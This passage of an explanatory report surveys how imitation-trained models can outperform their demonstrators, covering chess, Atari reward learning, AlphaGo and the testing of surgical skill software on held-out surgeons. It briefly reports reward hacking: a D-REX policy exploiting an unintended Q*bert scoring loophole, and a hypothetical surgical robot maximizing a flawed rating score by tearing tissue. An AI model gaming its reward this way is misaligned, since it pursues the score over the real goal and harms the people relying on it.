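A model can do better if it takes the most probable actions more often than it predicts the experts would. A setting called *temperature* controls this. At a temperature of 1, the model takes each action as often as it predicts the experts would. Lower temperatures favour the most probable actions. If the model gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.1 changes them to about 98% and 2%. Close to zero, the model nearly always takes the action it predicts the group would take most often.

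Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling amounts to a majority vote among the experts. They prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always taking the most probable action would beat the best expert.

Suppose three experts face a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each is right in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

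$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

The vote is right 89.6% of the time, but this gain depends on the experts' errors being independent and on their having similar skill:

| The three experts | Best expert | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 89.6% |
| Each right 80% of the time, all wrong on the same 10% of cases, otherwise independent | 80% | 86.9% |
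| Each right 80% of the time, always wrong on the same cases | 80% | 80% |
| Right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time, with independent errors | 95% | 88.9% |

In the second row, adding more experts would not raise the vote's accuracy above 90%, because they would all get the same 10% of cases wrong. In the last row, the two weaker experts sometimes outvote the strongest one, so copying the strongest expert alone would work better.

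A vote among several people can correct one person's bad habits, but a single person's recordings can correct only her slips. If a surgeon makes the right choice 80% of the time in every situation and otherwise acts at random, the right choice is always her most common one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low-temperature copy of such an expert outperforms her, a result that resembles the clean-up effect in the flight simulators. But if she always makes the same mistake in a certain situation, more recordings of her will only make the copy more certain to repeat it.

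### Chess models that beat the players they imitated

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games from Lichess. They trained neural networks to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and limited each network to games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. During testing, a network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

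The team estimated each network's strength from 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels. They had rated those levels by playing them against Maia, a set of earlier networks that imitate human players.

At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. As the theory predicts, the first two networks outperformed their players only at low temperatures.

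To find out where the gain came from, the team used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the 1000 network. Lowering the temperature from 1 to the lowest value raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions and much larger in a few. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

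Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed because its training data were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't account for the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. As evidence, they took a million games from each data set and measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the data set limited to 1000 and least in the one limited to 1500.

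This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. The measurement covers mostly openings and endings, since nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. It also compares only three data sets, which differ in the players' skill as well as their diversity. None of the networks got much above 1500, which may simply be the most a fairly small network can reach without being given the board position. Training a larger network on the same games would help test this.

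The team also tried a task in which five simulated experts sorted points into ten categories, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts' rules differed enough and the temperature was low. Because the researchers controlled the diversity directly, this is cleaner evidence that diversity matters, though for a much easier problem than chess.

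### Would a vote help with elite experts?

The chess players were amateurs and the dataset was very large, so applying the result to elite experts is an inference. There are several reasons to expect a smaller gain.

Elite experts make fewer stray errors, so a majority vote has fewer to remove. Their remaining errors may also be more alike. Surgeons who trained at the same hospital, for example, may share a habit that none of them recognizes as a mistake, and a vote would preserve it. When elite surgeons disagree, a vote could also discard a minority view that is correct.

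Small data sets make it harder even to identify the majority's choice. Suppose surgeons choose correctly 60% of the time in a difficult situation with two options. In five independent recordings of that situation, the correct choice is the more common one only 68% of the time. With 101 recordings, that rises to about 98%. Many elite data sets will contain fewer than five examples of the most difficult situations.

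No two surgical movements are identical, so a model trained on surgeons would also have to group similar movements before it could favour the most common kind. Averaging the movements instead would bring back the problem of the cup and the vase.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways a copy can outperform its demonstrators: cancelling out their errors, learning from the right specialist for each problem, and combining knowledge that no single expert has. The researchers tested all three with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about fictional people and places. Each expert had some true beliefs and some false ones. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs, then had the models complete sentences about the facts.

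In one experiment to test whether errors cancel, each of 100 experts received a random 20% of the facts. The trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones, so the right answer usually got the most votes. Abreu and colleagues chose each expert's errors independently. If 25 of the 80 had shared the same misconception, that wrong answer would have won.

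Shared misconceptions matter less if people mostly contribute where they are skilled. Suppose two surgeons each do two kinds of operation. One makes the right decision 95% of the time in the first kind and 65% in the second, and the other has the opposite strengths. Over equal numbers of both kinds, each averages 80%. If 90% of the recordings of each operation come from the surgeon who is better at it, even an exact copy is right

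$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.65=0.92$$

of the time. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert contributes equally in every situation. With equal contributions, the copy would be right 80% of the time, and if each surgeon recorded mainly the operation she was worse at, it would be right only 68% of the time.

Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, a model could get nearly everything right, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects.

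This route looks promising for elite experts, because they often specialize. Engineers could record each surgeon on the operations for which she has the best results. But the policy needs to recognize which kind of operation it is performing. The best surgeon for an operation may also receive the hardest patients, in which case the policy would learn little about routine cases from her recordings.

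Combining knowledge from different experts was harder. One simulated expert might know where a singer was born, and another might know who governs that town. The researchers asked the model who governs the singer's birthplace, a question neither expert could answer. After training on 80,000 two-step examples that each drew on a single expert's knowledge, the model answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%. Accuracy rose to more than 60% when the model first wrote out the intermediate step, in this case the town, and then only had to recall what one expert knew about it.

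A surgical robot might similarly combine one surgeon's way of exposing a blood vessel with another's way of sewing it. But unlike facts about singers and towns, surgical techniques may not always fit together. The second surgeon's stitch might need a wider opening than the first surgeon makes.

### Can predicting people require knowing more than they do?

A copy might also need to understand something its demonstrators didn't. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the AI-risk website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the laws of its motion. A model predicting Brahe's next entry would do better if it worked out those laws, because the entries depended on the planet as well as on Brahe.

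This is an argument about what training can reward, not an experiment. According to the same page, language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's laws. But the argument applies to recordings of surgery, which also show how tissue responds. A model trained to predict the next image might learn more about tissue than any surgeon could explain.

A robot trained to predict a surgeon's next movement would use a better understanding of the tissue to predict her movements more accurately, including her mistakes. To choose better movements than hers, it would also need some measure of which movements are better.

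### Learning a goal from ranked attempts

One way to get such a measure is to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, present a method called T-REX. It trains a neural network to give every situation a reward, so that better-ranked attempts earn higher totals. If attempts $i$ and $j$ have total rewards $R_i$ and $R_j$, the network gives $j$ a probability of being the better one equal to

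$$P(j \text{ beats } i)=\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make these probabilities match the ranking. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the inferred reward, and the policy may outperform the best demonstration as a result.

Suppose a surgeon's stitches miss the mark by 3 mm, 2 mm and 1 mm, and a colleague ranks them from worst to best in that order. The pattern suggests that a stitch that hits the mark would be better still, although the recordings contain none. But if the same stitches took 60, 50 and 40 seconds, the network might also learn to rate a five-second stitch higher. T-REX assumes that the demonstrator has a goal and that the ranking reflects it. For the copy to surpass her, the pattern must also continue beyond the attempts she made.

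In tests on eight Atari games, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, the one game where it did worse, it scored 0 against 13,235. The demonstrators were partly trained programs, which left plenty of room for improvement. The T-REX scores also come from the best of three training runs. When trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX clearly beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

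T-REX also worked with imperfect rankings. When paid online workers compared videos of the games, they ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In simulated walking and running tasks, it also worked when the researchers ranked later attempts by a learning program above earlier ones. Recordings of a surgeon from her training onwards could supply a similar ranking, if she kept improving, though this would reveal less about differences between her most recent operations.

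### Creating worse attempts automatically

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copy with different amounts of random action mixed in.
3. Rank the runs with less randomness above those with more.
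4. Infer a reward from the ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy to maximize it.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance at the true goal and that more randomness worsens results. Both assumptions roughly held in the researchers' tests, and D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. As before, the demonstrators were partly trained programs and the scores came from the best of three runs. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not decline as steadily with added randomness in more complex tasks.

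A model may also learn the wrong lesson about elite experts from random actions. If engineers added random movements to a copy of a surgeon, the model would learn from the ranking that an unsteady needle is bad. It might learn nothing about what separates an excellent surgeon from a very good one if both are steady but differ in judgement.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also proved a condition under which a policy is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator:

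$$J^*-J_D>d+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible total score, $J_D$ is the demonstrator's total score, $e$ is the largest error in the inferred reward for any situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The term $d$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from ideal behaviour.

The condition is easiest to meet with a poor demonstrator. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the best possible score is 100, or one point per step, and reinforcement learning works perfectly, so that $d$ is zero. The policy is then guaranteed to outperform a novice who scores 60 if every inferred reward is within 0.2 of the true one, but for an elite expert who scores 98, every reward has to be within 0.01. The policy may still outperform the expert if the rewards are less accurate than that, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

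### Adding exploration

More recent methods encourage a policy to try things the demonstrator didn't do. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduce ILDE, which rewards the policy for behaving like the demonstrator, for reaching situations the policy has rarely visited, and for events that a model trained on the demonstrations fails to predict.

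ILDE beat the demonstrator in all six Atari games tested, with an average score 5.33 times as high. The demonstrator was again a trained program, and ILDE was given only a tenth of its play up to the first lost life. ILDE's results varied widely between training runs. In StarGunner, for example, it averaged 25,361 with a standard deviation of 38,557, while the demonstrator averaged 22,495.

Most of this success came from exploration, not imitation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the reward for resembling the demonstrator, the average was still 4.71 times the demonstrator's score. With that reward alone, it was 0.37 times the demonstrator's score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that seeking novelty also advances the true goal. That assumption is reasonable in many games, where a player who survives and makes progress keeps seeing new things, but it could fail in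 surgery, where the most novel event may be a sudden bleed.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) instead gives the learner the task's actual reward. The algorithm is given the situations an expert passed through, but not the expert's actions. It uses these situations to speed up its own trial and error, and relies on them less when it estimates that it can do better alone. The method assumes that the expert and the learner have the same goal, so a recording of a surgeon trying to save time could mislead a robot rewarded for protecting tissue.

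An extension lets a learner that can't perform the expert's actions look for another route to the situations the expert reached. This could help when robot and human bodies differ, as with a surgical robot that has a smaller range of movements than a human hand, but the robot would still need a true reward to learn from.

### From predicting Go moves to winning

Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, has such a reward because its rules determine who has won. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company DeepMind trained AlphaGo first to imitate human players and then to improve on them.

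The AlphaGo team trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an online server. It predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Up to this point, small gains in prediction accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger.

The team then copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. The copy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves from won games more likely. It won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had only learned to imitate people. Both networks had the same structure and learned from the same human games, so this is a fairly direct comparison between training to predict experts and training to win.

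AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, and it played better when the imitation network, rather than the reinforcement-learning network, suggested which moves to consider. Silver and colleagues think this was because people choose a wider variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The complete program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

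In 2017, DeepMind removed the human games from training. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. In every position, it searched ahead to find a better move than its network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search had found, which improved the next round of searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

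For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, and at first it also played better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. As with the copies of the F-16 pilot, predicting human choices more accurately didn't mean performing better.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that were previously unknown. It also learned some things in a different order from humans, since it was slow to learn ladders, the long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Some of its strength came from search rather than from what the network had learned. A larger version, trained for longer, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

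### Why a complete score matters

A score based on winning doesn't depend on what human players would do. If an unfamiliar move wins more games, training makes the model more likely to play it, even if every expert would have called it a mistake. Unlike a measure of similarity to experts, the score is also just as accurate for play above the human level as below it.

Several other features of Go made this possible. The result is all that matters in a game of Go, and the program receives it as soon as the game ends. The rules also provide a perfect simulator, so the program could lose millions of games without harming anyone.

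Surgery has many useful measures but no equally complete score. Speed and accuracy leave out tissue damage and healing, while complications may appear days later and depend on more than the surgeon's skill. Surgeons also have to weigh outcomes against each other, such as a lower risk of the disease returning against a higher risk of nerve damage, and patients may reasonably prefer different trade-offs.

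In surgery, feedback is slow even when the outcome is clear. Suppose a robot matched the 5.2% complication rate of the top-rated surgeons in Michigan, and a change in its technique lowered the rate to 4.2%. Researchers would need about 7,000 operations with each technique to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in three days, and losing a game did no harm.

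A simulator could supply millions of attempts, but it would score the robot on simulated tissue. Reinforcement learning could then exploit any difference from real tissue, as it exploited a fault in the Atari game Q*bert. A policy trained by D-REX found a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points, which the designers hadn't intended.

Robots may still surpass surgeons on parts of an operation that engineers can measure well, such as placing a needle on a mark. A robot might damage tissue to get a better score, so engineers could also penalize it for moving very differently from the surgeon. The stronger the penalty, the less the robot can improve on the surgeon.

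## Tests on surgeons, athletes and pilots left out of training

Most of the experiments so far compared an AI model with the people it had learned from. To find out whether a learned skill extends to other people, researchers have to leave some people's recordings out of training and test on those. In surgery, the clearest examples come from software that rates skill, not from robots that operate.

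### Recognizing the person instead of the skill

Software can sometimes pass a held-out-trial test by recognizing people it saw in training. JIGSAWS gives each of its eight surgeons a single skill label based on hours of experience with the robot. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment* (Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can identify a surgeon by tempo or instrument handling, then repeat the label it saw for that surgeon in training. It could get every answer right without learning anything about skill. A held-out-person test prevents this by using only surgeons who were left out of training.

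Surgeons are distinctive enough for the shortcut to work. *Deep Neural Networks for the Assessment of Surgical Skills* (Yanik, Intes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 studies. In one of them, a network told four surgeons of similar expertise apart with 83.4% accuracy.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with an imaginary test that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person makes ten recordings. Software that trains on nine recordings of the slow healthy person learns that 0.4 means "healthy" and classifies the tenth correctly. The same happens with the other three people, so the software scores 100%. If it has not trained on the slow healthy person, it will probably misdiagnose them, because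 their speed falls between those of the two patients. Its accuracy on new people is about 50%, no better than guessing.

Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect in real data. Thirty people had carried a smartphone during six everyday activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, and the software had to recognize the activity from about 2.5 seconds of motion. When the researchers split the recordings at random, so that the same people appeared in both training and testing, the error rate was about 2% however many people they included. When they instead tested the software on people left out of training, the error rate was 27% after training on one person, 9% after training on 15 and about 7% after training on 29.

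Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that predicted medical outcomes from phone or wearable sensor data, and 28 of them used the easier test, splitting the data by recording. Among studies that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by recording and 13.0% for those that split by person. The studies tackled different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

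### The argument over which test to use

Two reviewers of that paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, published their views alongside a reply from Saeb's group in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little agrees that software can use people's identity as a shortcut but argues that a different test exposes the shortcut without removing it. Testing on people left out of training can also miss other shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than all the patients, software that only detects age will pass the test.

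Little also warns that a poor score may not mean the software relies on identity. People differ so much that holding one out may remove a pattern the software needed to learn. The low score would then reflect a gap in the training data. With few people, the score also depends heavily on who they are. Little suggests running both tests and looking for the cause of any large difference.

Saeb's group replies that software meant to diagnose new patients has to be tested on new people. If a small data set is split by recording, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and software could appear to diagnose Parkinson's from the length of a person's nose. The group says it would bet against the stocks of start-ups that rely on such tests. Varoquaux agrees that the intended use should decide the test. A device that follows one patient over time, for instance, should be tested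 on that patient's later recordings.

Saeb's group is right that only a test on new surgeons can support a claim about new surgeons. Little's warning matters when interpreting failures, especially when a data set contains only two experts.

### Why more recordings of the same people barely help

The *effective sample size* puts a number on how much repeated recordings can show about people in general. If a data set has $n$ recordings, and each person made $m$ of them, it is

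$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two recordings of the same person, which equals the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. If $\rho$ is 0, a surgeon's attempts are no more alike than attempts by different surgeons, and each recording counts as an independent observation. If $\rho$ is 1, all of a surgeon's attempts give the same measurement, so more recordings of her add no information.

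Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 for the time a surgeon takes over a stitch:

| Surgeons | Attempts each | Recordings | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 125 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 19.0 |

Recording 960 more stitches by the same surgeons adds less than half an observation, while recording 40 stitches by eight new surgeons doubles the total. To see why, take the average time over $k$ surgeons. If single attempts have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of that average is

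$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{km}$$

The first term comes from which surgeons took part, and the second from chance variation between each surgeon's attempts. With eight surgeons and five attempts each, the terms are $0.1\sigma^2$ and $0.005\sigma^2$. More attempts per surgeon shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. Even with unlimited attempts, the effective sample size can't exceed $8/0.8 = 10$, so the estimate can't be more precise than one from ten surgeons observed once each.

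Cutting recordings into pieces doesn't get around this limit. *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Network for Objective Skill Evaluation* (Wang and Majewicz Fey, 2018) used about 40 JIGSAWS recordings of each task, which is very few for training a neural network. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping two-second pieces and counted the movements of the surgeon's controls and of the robot's instruments as separate examples. This gave 6,290 examples of suturing, but if $\rho$ were still 0.8, they would be worth about ten independent ones. The network put 93.4% of the suturing pieces in the right skill category, in a test that held out trials but not surgeons.

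For the skill labels, $\rho$ is 1 because a surgeon's label is the same for all of her attempts at a task. Recording more of her attempts still gives only one example of a person with her level of experience.

Little counters that recordings can cluster by person without depending on one another. In voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, the average correlation between one recording and the next by the same person was only 0.06. But this correlation is a different quantity from $\rho$. Suppose a surgeon's stitches land 2 mm from the mark on average and scatter randomly around that figure. Once we know her average, one stitch doesn't help to predict the next. For a new surgeon we don't know the average, so we can learn a good deal about the rest of her stitches from the first. Little's model suits a study concerned only with its participants, but the clustering matters for a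 claim about surgeons in general, which treats the participants as a sample.

### One expert left to learn from

JIGSAWS contains 39 recordings of suturing, 36 of knot-tying and 28 of passing a needle through metal hoops. Its eight surgeons are two experts, two intermediates and four novices, all of whom reported their own hours of experience.

In *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019) trained a network to sort these recordings into the three categories from video alone. The network had already been trained on a large public collection of human action videos. Its accuracy on held-out trials ranged from 95.1% to 100%, depending on the task and how the researchers processed the video.

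Funke and colleagues doubted that a held-out-person test on JIGSAWS could give a meaningful result. With one expert held out, only one remains in the training data, and the network can't separate that person's own habits from those that come from expertise. When they ran the test on knot-tying, the network correctly classified most of the novices' attempts but did poorly on those of intermediates and experts. This is the situation Little warned about. The result shows that the network couldn't learn expertise from one expert, but it doesn't show whether 20 experts would have been enough.

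A success would also be weak evidence. If software correctly rated both experts when researchers left them out of training, its failure rate on other experts could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by using easier tests. None of the 25 studies that Yanik and colleagues reviewed relied on a held-out-person test alone, and six reported no method of cross-validation. Three studies trained a network only on experts and rated everyone else by how far they departed from the experts' behaviour. With so few experts, such a rating could penalize a good surgeon for a style that none of the experts shared.

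### Scores on surgeons the software had never seen

Rezaei and colleagues tested 12 versions of a program that rates skill from video. On trials left out of training, all 12 scored 100% in all three JIGSAWS tasks. On surgeons left out of training, their scores ranged from 75.0% to 97.3%, so the versions differed much more than the easier test showed. The best version scored at least 96.2% in every task. They picked it after seeing these results and describe its scores as an upper estimate.

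Of the 36 scores on held-out surgeons, 27 were exactly 75% or 87.5%. A program would get those scores if it was right about every attempt by six or seven of the eight surgeons and wrong about every attempt by the others. The program may not have failed exactly that way, but the test still has only eight independent cases.

*Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (Hu, Ranne and colleagues, 2026) trained seven networks to predict scores instead of categories. A surgeon had marked each JIGSAWS suturing attempt from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as respect for tissue and needle handling. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual marks, where 1 means the network put the attempts in the right order and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the marks.

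| Input | Type of network | Held-out trials | Held-out surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Image network | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| Video | Image network with memory | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Video | Transformer | 0.821 | 0.635 |
| Motion | Network with memory | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Motion | Transformer | 0.560 | −0.013 |
| Both | Network with memory | 0.857 | 0.671 |
| Both | Transformer | 0.808 | 0.654 |

A network with memory processes a recording moment by moment and carries information forward. A transformer compares all the moments in a stretch of the recording at once. The image network without memory did best on held-out trials but came sixth on held-out surgeons. The version with memory lost almost no accuracy on held-out surgeons. The transformer that used only motion learned nothing that applied to held-out surgeons.

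Choosing a network by its score on held-out trials would therefore have led to a poor choice. It is less certain that memory makes ratings carry over to new surgeons, because the ranking could change with another eight surgeons. The network that combined video with motion also had memory, and its score still dropped sharply.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on attempts at one skill level could rate attempts at other levels. They trained one network on attempts marked 1 on at least one of three aspects, another on attempts marked 2 on at least one, and so on up to 5. They tested each network on attempts with the same mark on all three aspects. Training on attempts marked 1 gave the worst results, and training on higher marks often worked better than training on lower ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that recordings of skilled surgeons are more valuable for training.

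This is weak evidence for recording elite experts. The researchers split the attempts by mark rather than by surgeon, so one person's attempts could appear in both training and testing. A network trained mostly on 4s will also tend to output 4 for any input. On attempts marked 3 throughout, the motion network trained on 4s did best, followed by those trained on 2s, 5s and 1s. Networks that simply repeated their usual training mark would be one point off if trained on 4s or 2s, and two points off if trained on 5s or 1s. The order of the results also fits that explanation.

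### Ratings across hospitals and groups of surgeons

JIGSAWS surgeons worked on a bench in front of a fixed camera. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes SAIS, a system for videos of real robotic operations. SAIS identifies the steps of an operation and the surgeon's actions, rates how well she performed them, and indicates how much each part of the video contributed to its output. Moving such a system to another hospital can be harder than testing it on a new surgeon at the same one, because the patients, the camera and the surgeons' training may all differ.

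*Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) examined whether SAIS's errors in rating videos from three hospitals differed between groups of surgeons. According to a commentary, *Bias in AI-based models for medical applications*, SAIS rated skills such as needle handling and needle driving reliably overall, but it sometimes rated good work as poor, which the researchers called *underskilling*, or poor work as good (*overskilling*). The rates of both errors differed between groups of surgeons.

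The measure of underskilling was based on the share of low ratings that were correct, which depends on the group's skill as well as on how the software rates it. Suppose software correctly rates 90% of good performances and 90% of poor ones in two groups. If 80% of the first group's performances are good, 31% of its low ratings are wrong. If only half of the second group's performances are good, 10% of its low ratings are wrong. This gap comes entirely from the difference in skill between the groups, but it would still matter to a surgeon in the first group who lost a job because of a wrong low rating.

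Kiyasseh and colleagues reduced the bias by training the system on human visual explanations, which mark the parts of a video that justify a rating. This may make the system less likely to rely on features that merely accompany skill in one group, such as the look of a particular hospital's video. But it also builds the explainers' idea of good technique into the standard. If they all overlooked an unusual but effective way of holding the needle, the system could learn to overlook it too.

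The system's explanations can also be unfair, and a surgeon who gets an accurate rating with a faulty explanation may practise the wrong thing. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examines whether the frames SAIS highlights match what expert surgeons would expect, and whether those highlights are equally reliable for different groups, such as novices and experts.

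### Athletes and pilots

The classifier that named the event in all 57 throws by seven German decathletes was tested on athletes left out of its training. It couldn't have done better with familiar athletes, so there was no loss of accuracy. If the throws were independent, the true error rate would be at most about 5%, at 95% confidence. But because only seven athletes were tested, the classifier could still make errors with as many as 35% of new athletes, at the same confidence level.

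Judging technique is harder than identifying the event. The difference between a good throw and an excellent one may be no larger than the difference between two athletes' personal styles. If so, accuracy could fall sharply for athletes left out of training.

Camacho and Brazdil's F-16 experiment was a held-out-trial test, because the same pilot flew the training turns and the test turns. If $\rho$ were 0.8, his 90 turns would count as only about 1.2 independent observations of how pilots fly. The 25 amateurs who flew aerobatic manoeuvres made about 157 attempts at each one between them, which would count as about 30 observations at the same $\rho$. Researchers could train a model to imitate 24 of the amateurs, compare it with the 25th, and repeat this with each amateur left out in turn. This would show how well the group's flying predicts a newcomer's, but only for amateurs.

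Software that detects a pilot's mental workload could avoid one weakness of JIGSAWS, because every pilot can fly both an easy task and a hard one, so recognizing the pilot doesn't reveal the answer. But pilots have different baselines. Suppose one pilot's heart rate rises from 60 to 75 beats a minute under a heavy workload, and another's rises from 80 to 95. Software trained on the first pilot might set its threshold at about 68 and judge the second to be overloaded even during the easy task. Measuring the rise from each pilot's own baseline would fix this, but engineers would then need a short recording of every new pilot. They should include that recording in their tests and report that they did, because the resulting accuracy wouldn't apply to a pilot who hadn't been recorded.

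### Testing models of the very best

When only a handful of people are at the top of a field, leaving any of them out of training removes much of what a model could learn. Phillips and Sims (2025) discuss this problem in *Validating Predictive Models of Extreme Expertise in Complex Cognitive-Motor Skills*, which covers models of exceptional skill in surgery and the video game Tetris. They add that interpreting such a model often requires detailed knowledge of the field.

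They propose other checks, including "generative pseudo-interventions" and "retroactive longitudinal case studies". A pseudo-intervention changes something in the model that researchers can't easily change in a person. With Tetris, researchers might make a modelled player place pieces faster, change nothing else, and see whether the predicted score rises by a believable amount. In a retroactive case study, they could give the model one player's early games and check whether it predicts which weakness held her back until she overcame it.

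Phillips and Sims report that the results of their checks agreed very closely with the interpretations of people who know the fields well. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than correct predictions about new experts. Coaches and players sometimes share mistaken beliefs about what makes a champion, and the model may reproduce a mistake that the people judging it also make. In a case study, the player's later results are already on record and can show that the model is wrong. But a case study still tests the model on one person at different times, so success might not extend to the next champion.

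### Rating a stitch and sewing one

Software that rated every new surgeon correctly might still be useless for controlling a robot. It may be able to rate a stitch just by detecting that the surgeon hesitates, but a policy that controls a robot has to choose a movement at every moment of the stitch. The policy's mistakes also change what happens next, while a rating program's mistakes have no effect on the recording.

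A good rating program could still help to train a robot by supplying the score for reinforcement learning. But the robot would then be rewarded for anything the program wrongly rates as skilled. Hu and colleagues noticed that when a surgeon was pulling the needle through, their motion-based network often gave higher scores and their video-based network gave lower ones. They suggest that the pull looked smooth from the motion of the instruments alone, but the video showed the tissue stretching. A robot trained to maximize the motion-based network's score could learn to pull smoothly but tear the wound.

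Testing a policy on people left out of training also requires a definition of success. Comparing the policy's movements with a new surgeon's in the same situations would show whether it represents surgeons it wasn't trained on. Letting the robot sew and measuring the wound would show whether it sews well, but not whether it sews as other experts would.

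## Trials of surgical robots trained on demonstrations

Robots trained on demonstrations have clipped and cut the tubes of pig gallbladders outside the body and removed the appendixes of live rabbits under a surgeon's supervision. The demonstrators were not always surgeons, and none of the studies reports choosing them by results, rank or peer judgement.

### Who sits at the console

As with JIGSAWS, most of these studies record a person steering the robot from a console. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up at Johns Hopkins University. The operator wears a headset showing a three-dimensional view from the endoscope, moves two of the robot's instruments with hand controls, and starts each recording with a foot pedal. Thirty times a second, the system saves images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments, along with the positions of the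 robot's joints and instrument tips.

The recordings cover the middle part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon closes a duct and an artery with three clips each and cuts between the clips. Hansen and colleagues split this part into 17 tasks and recorded them on 34 pig gallbladders *ex vivo* (outside the body). To reuse each organ, the operators used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors short of closing until the last repetition. They made more than 18,000 demonstrations, totaling about 20 hours. In 5,155 of these, the operator deliberately started from a bad position and showed how to recover.

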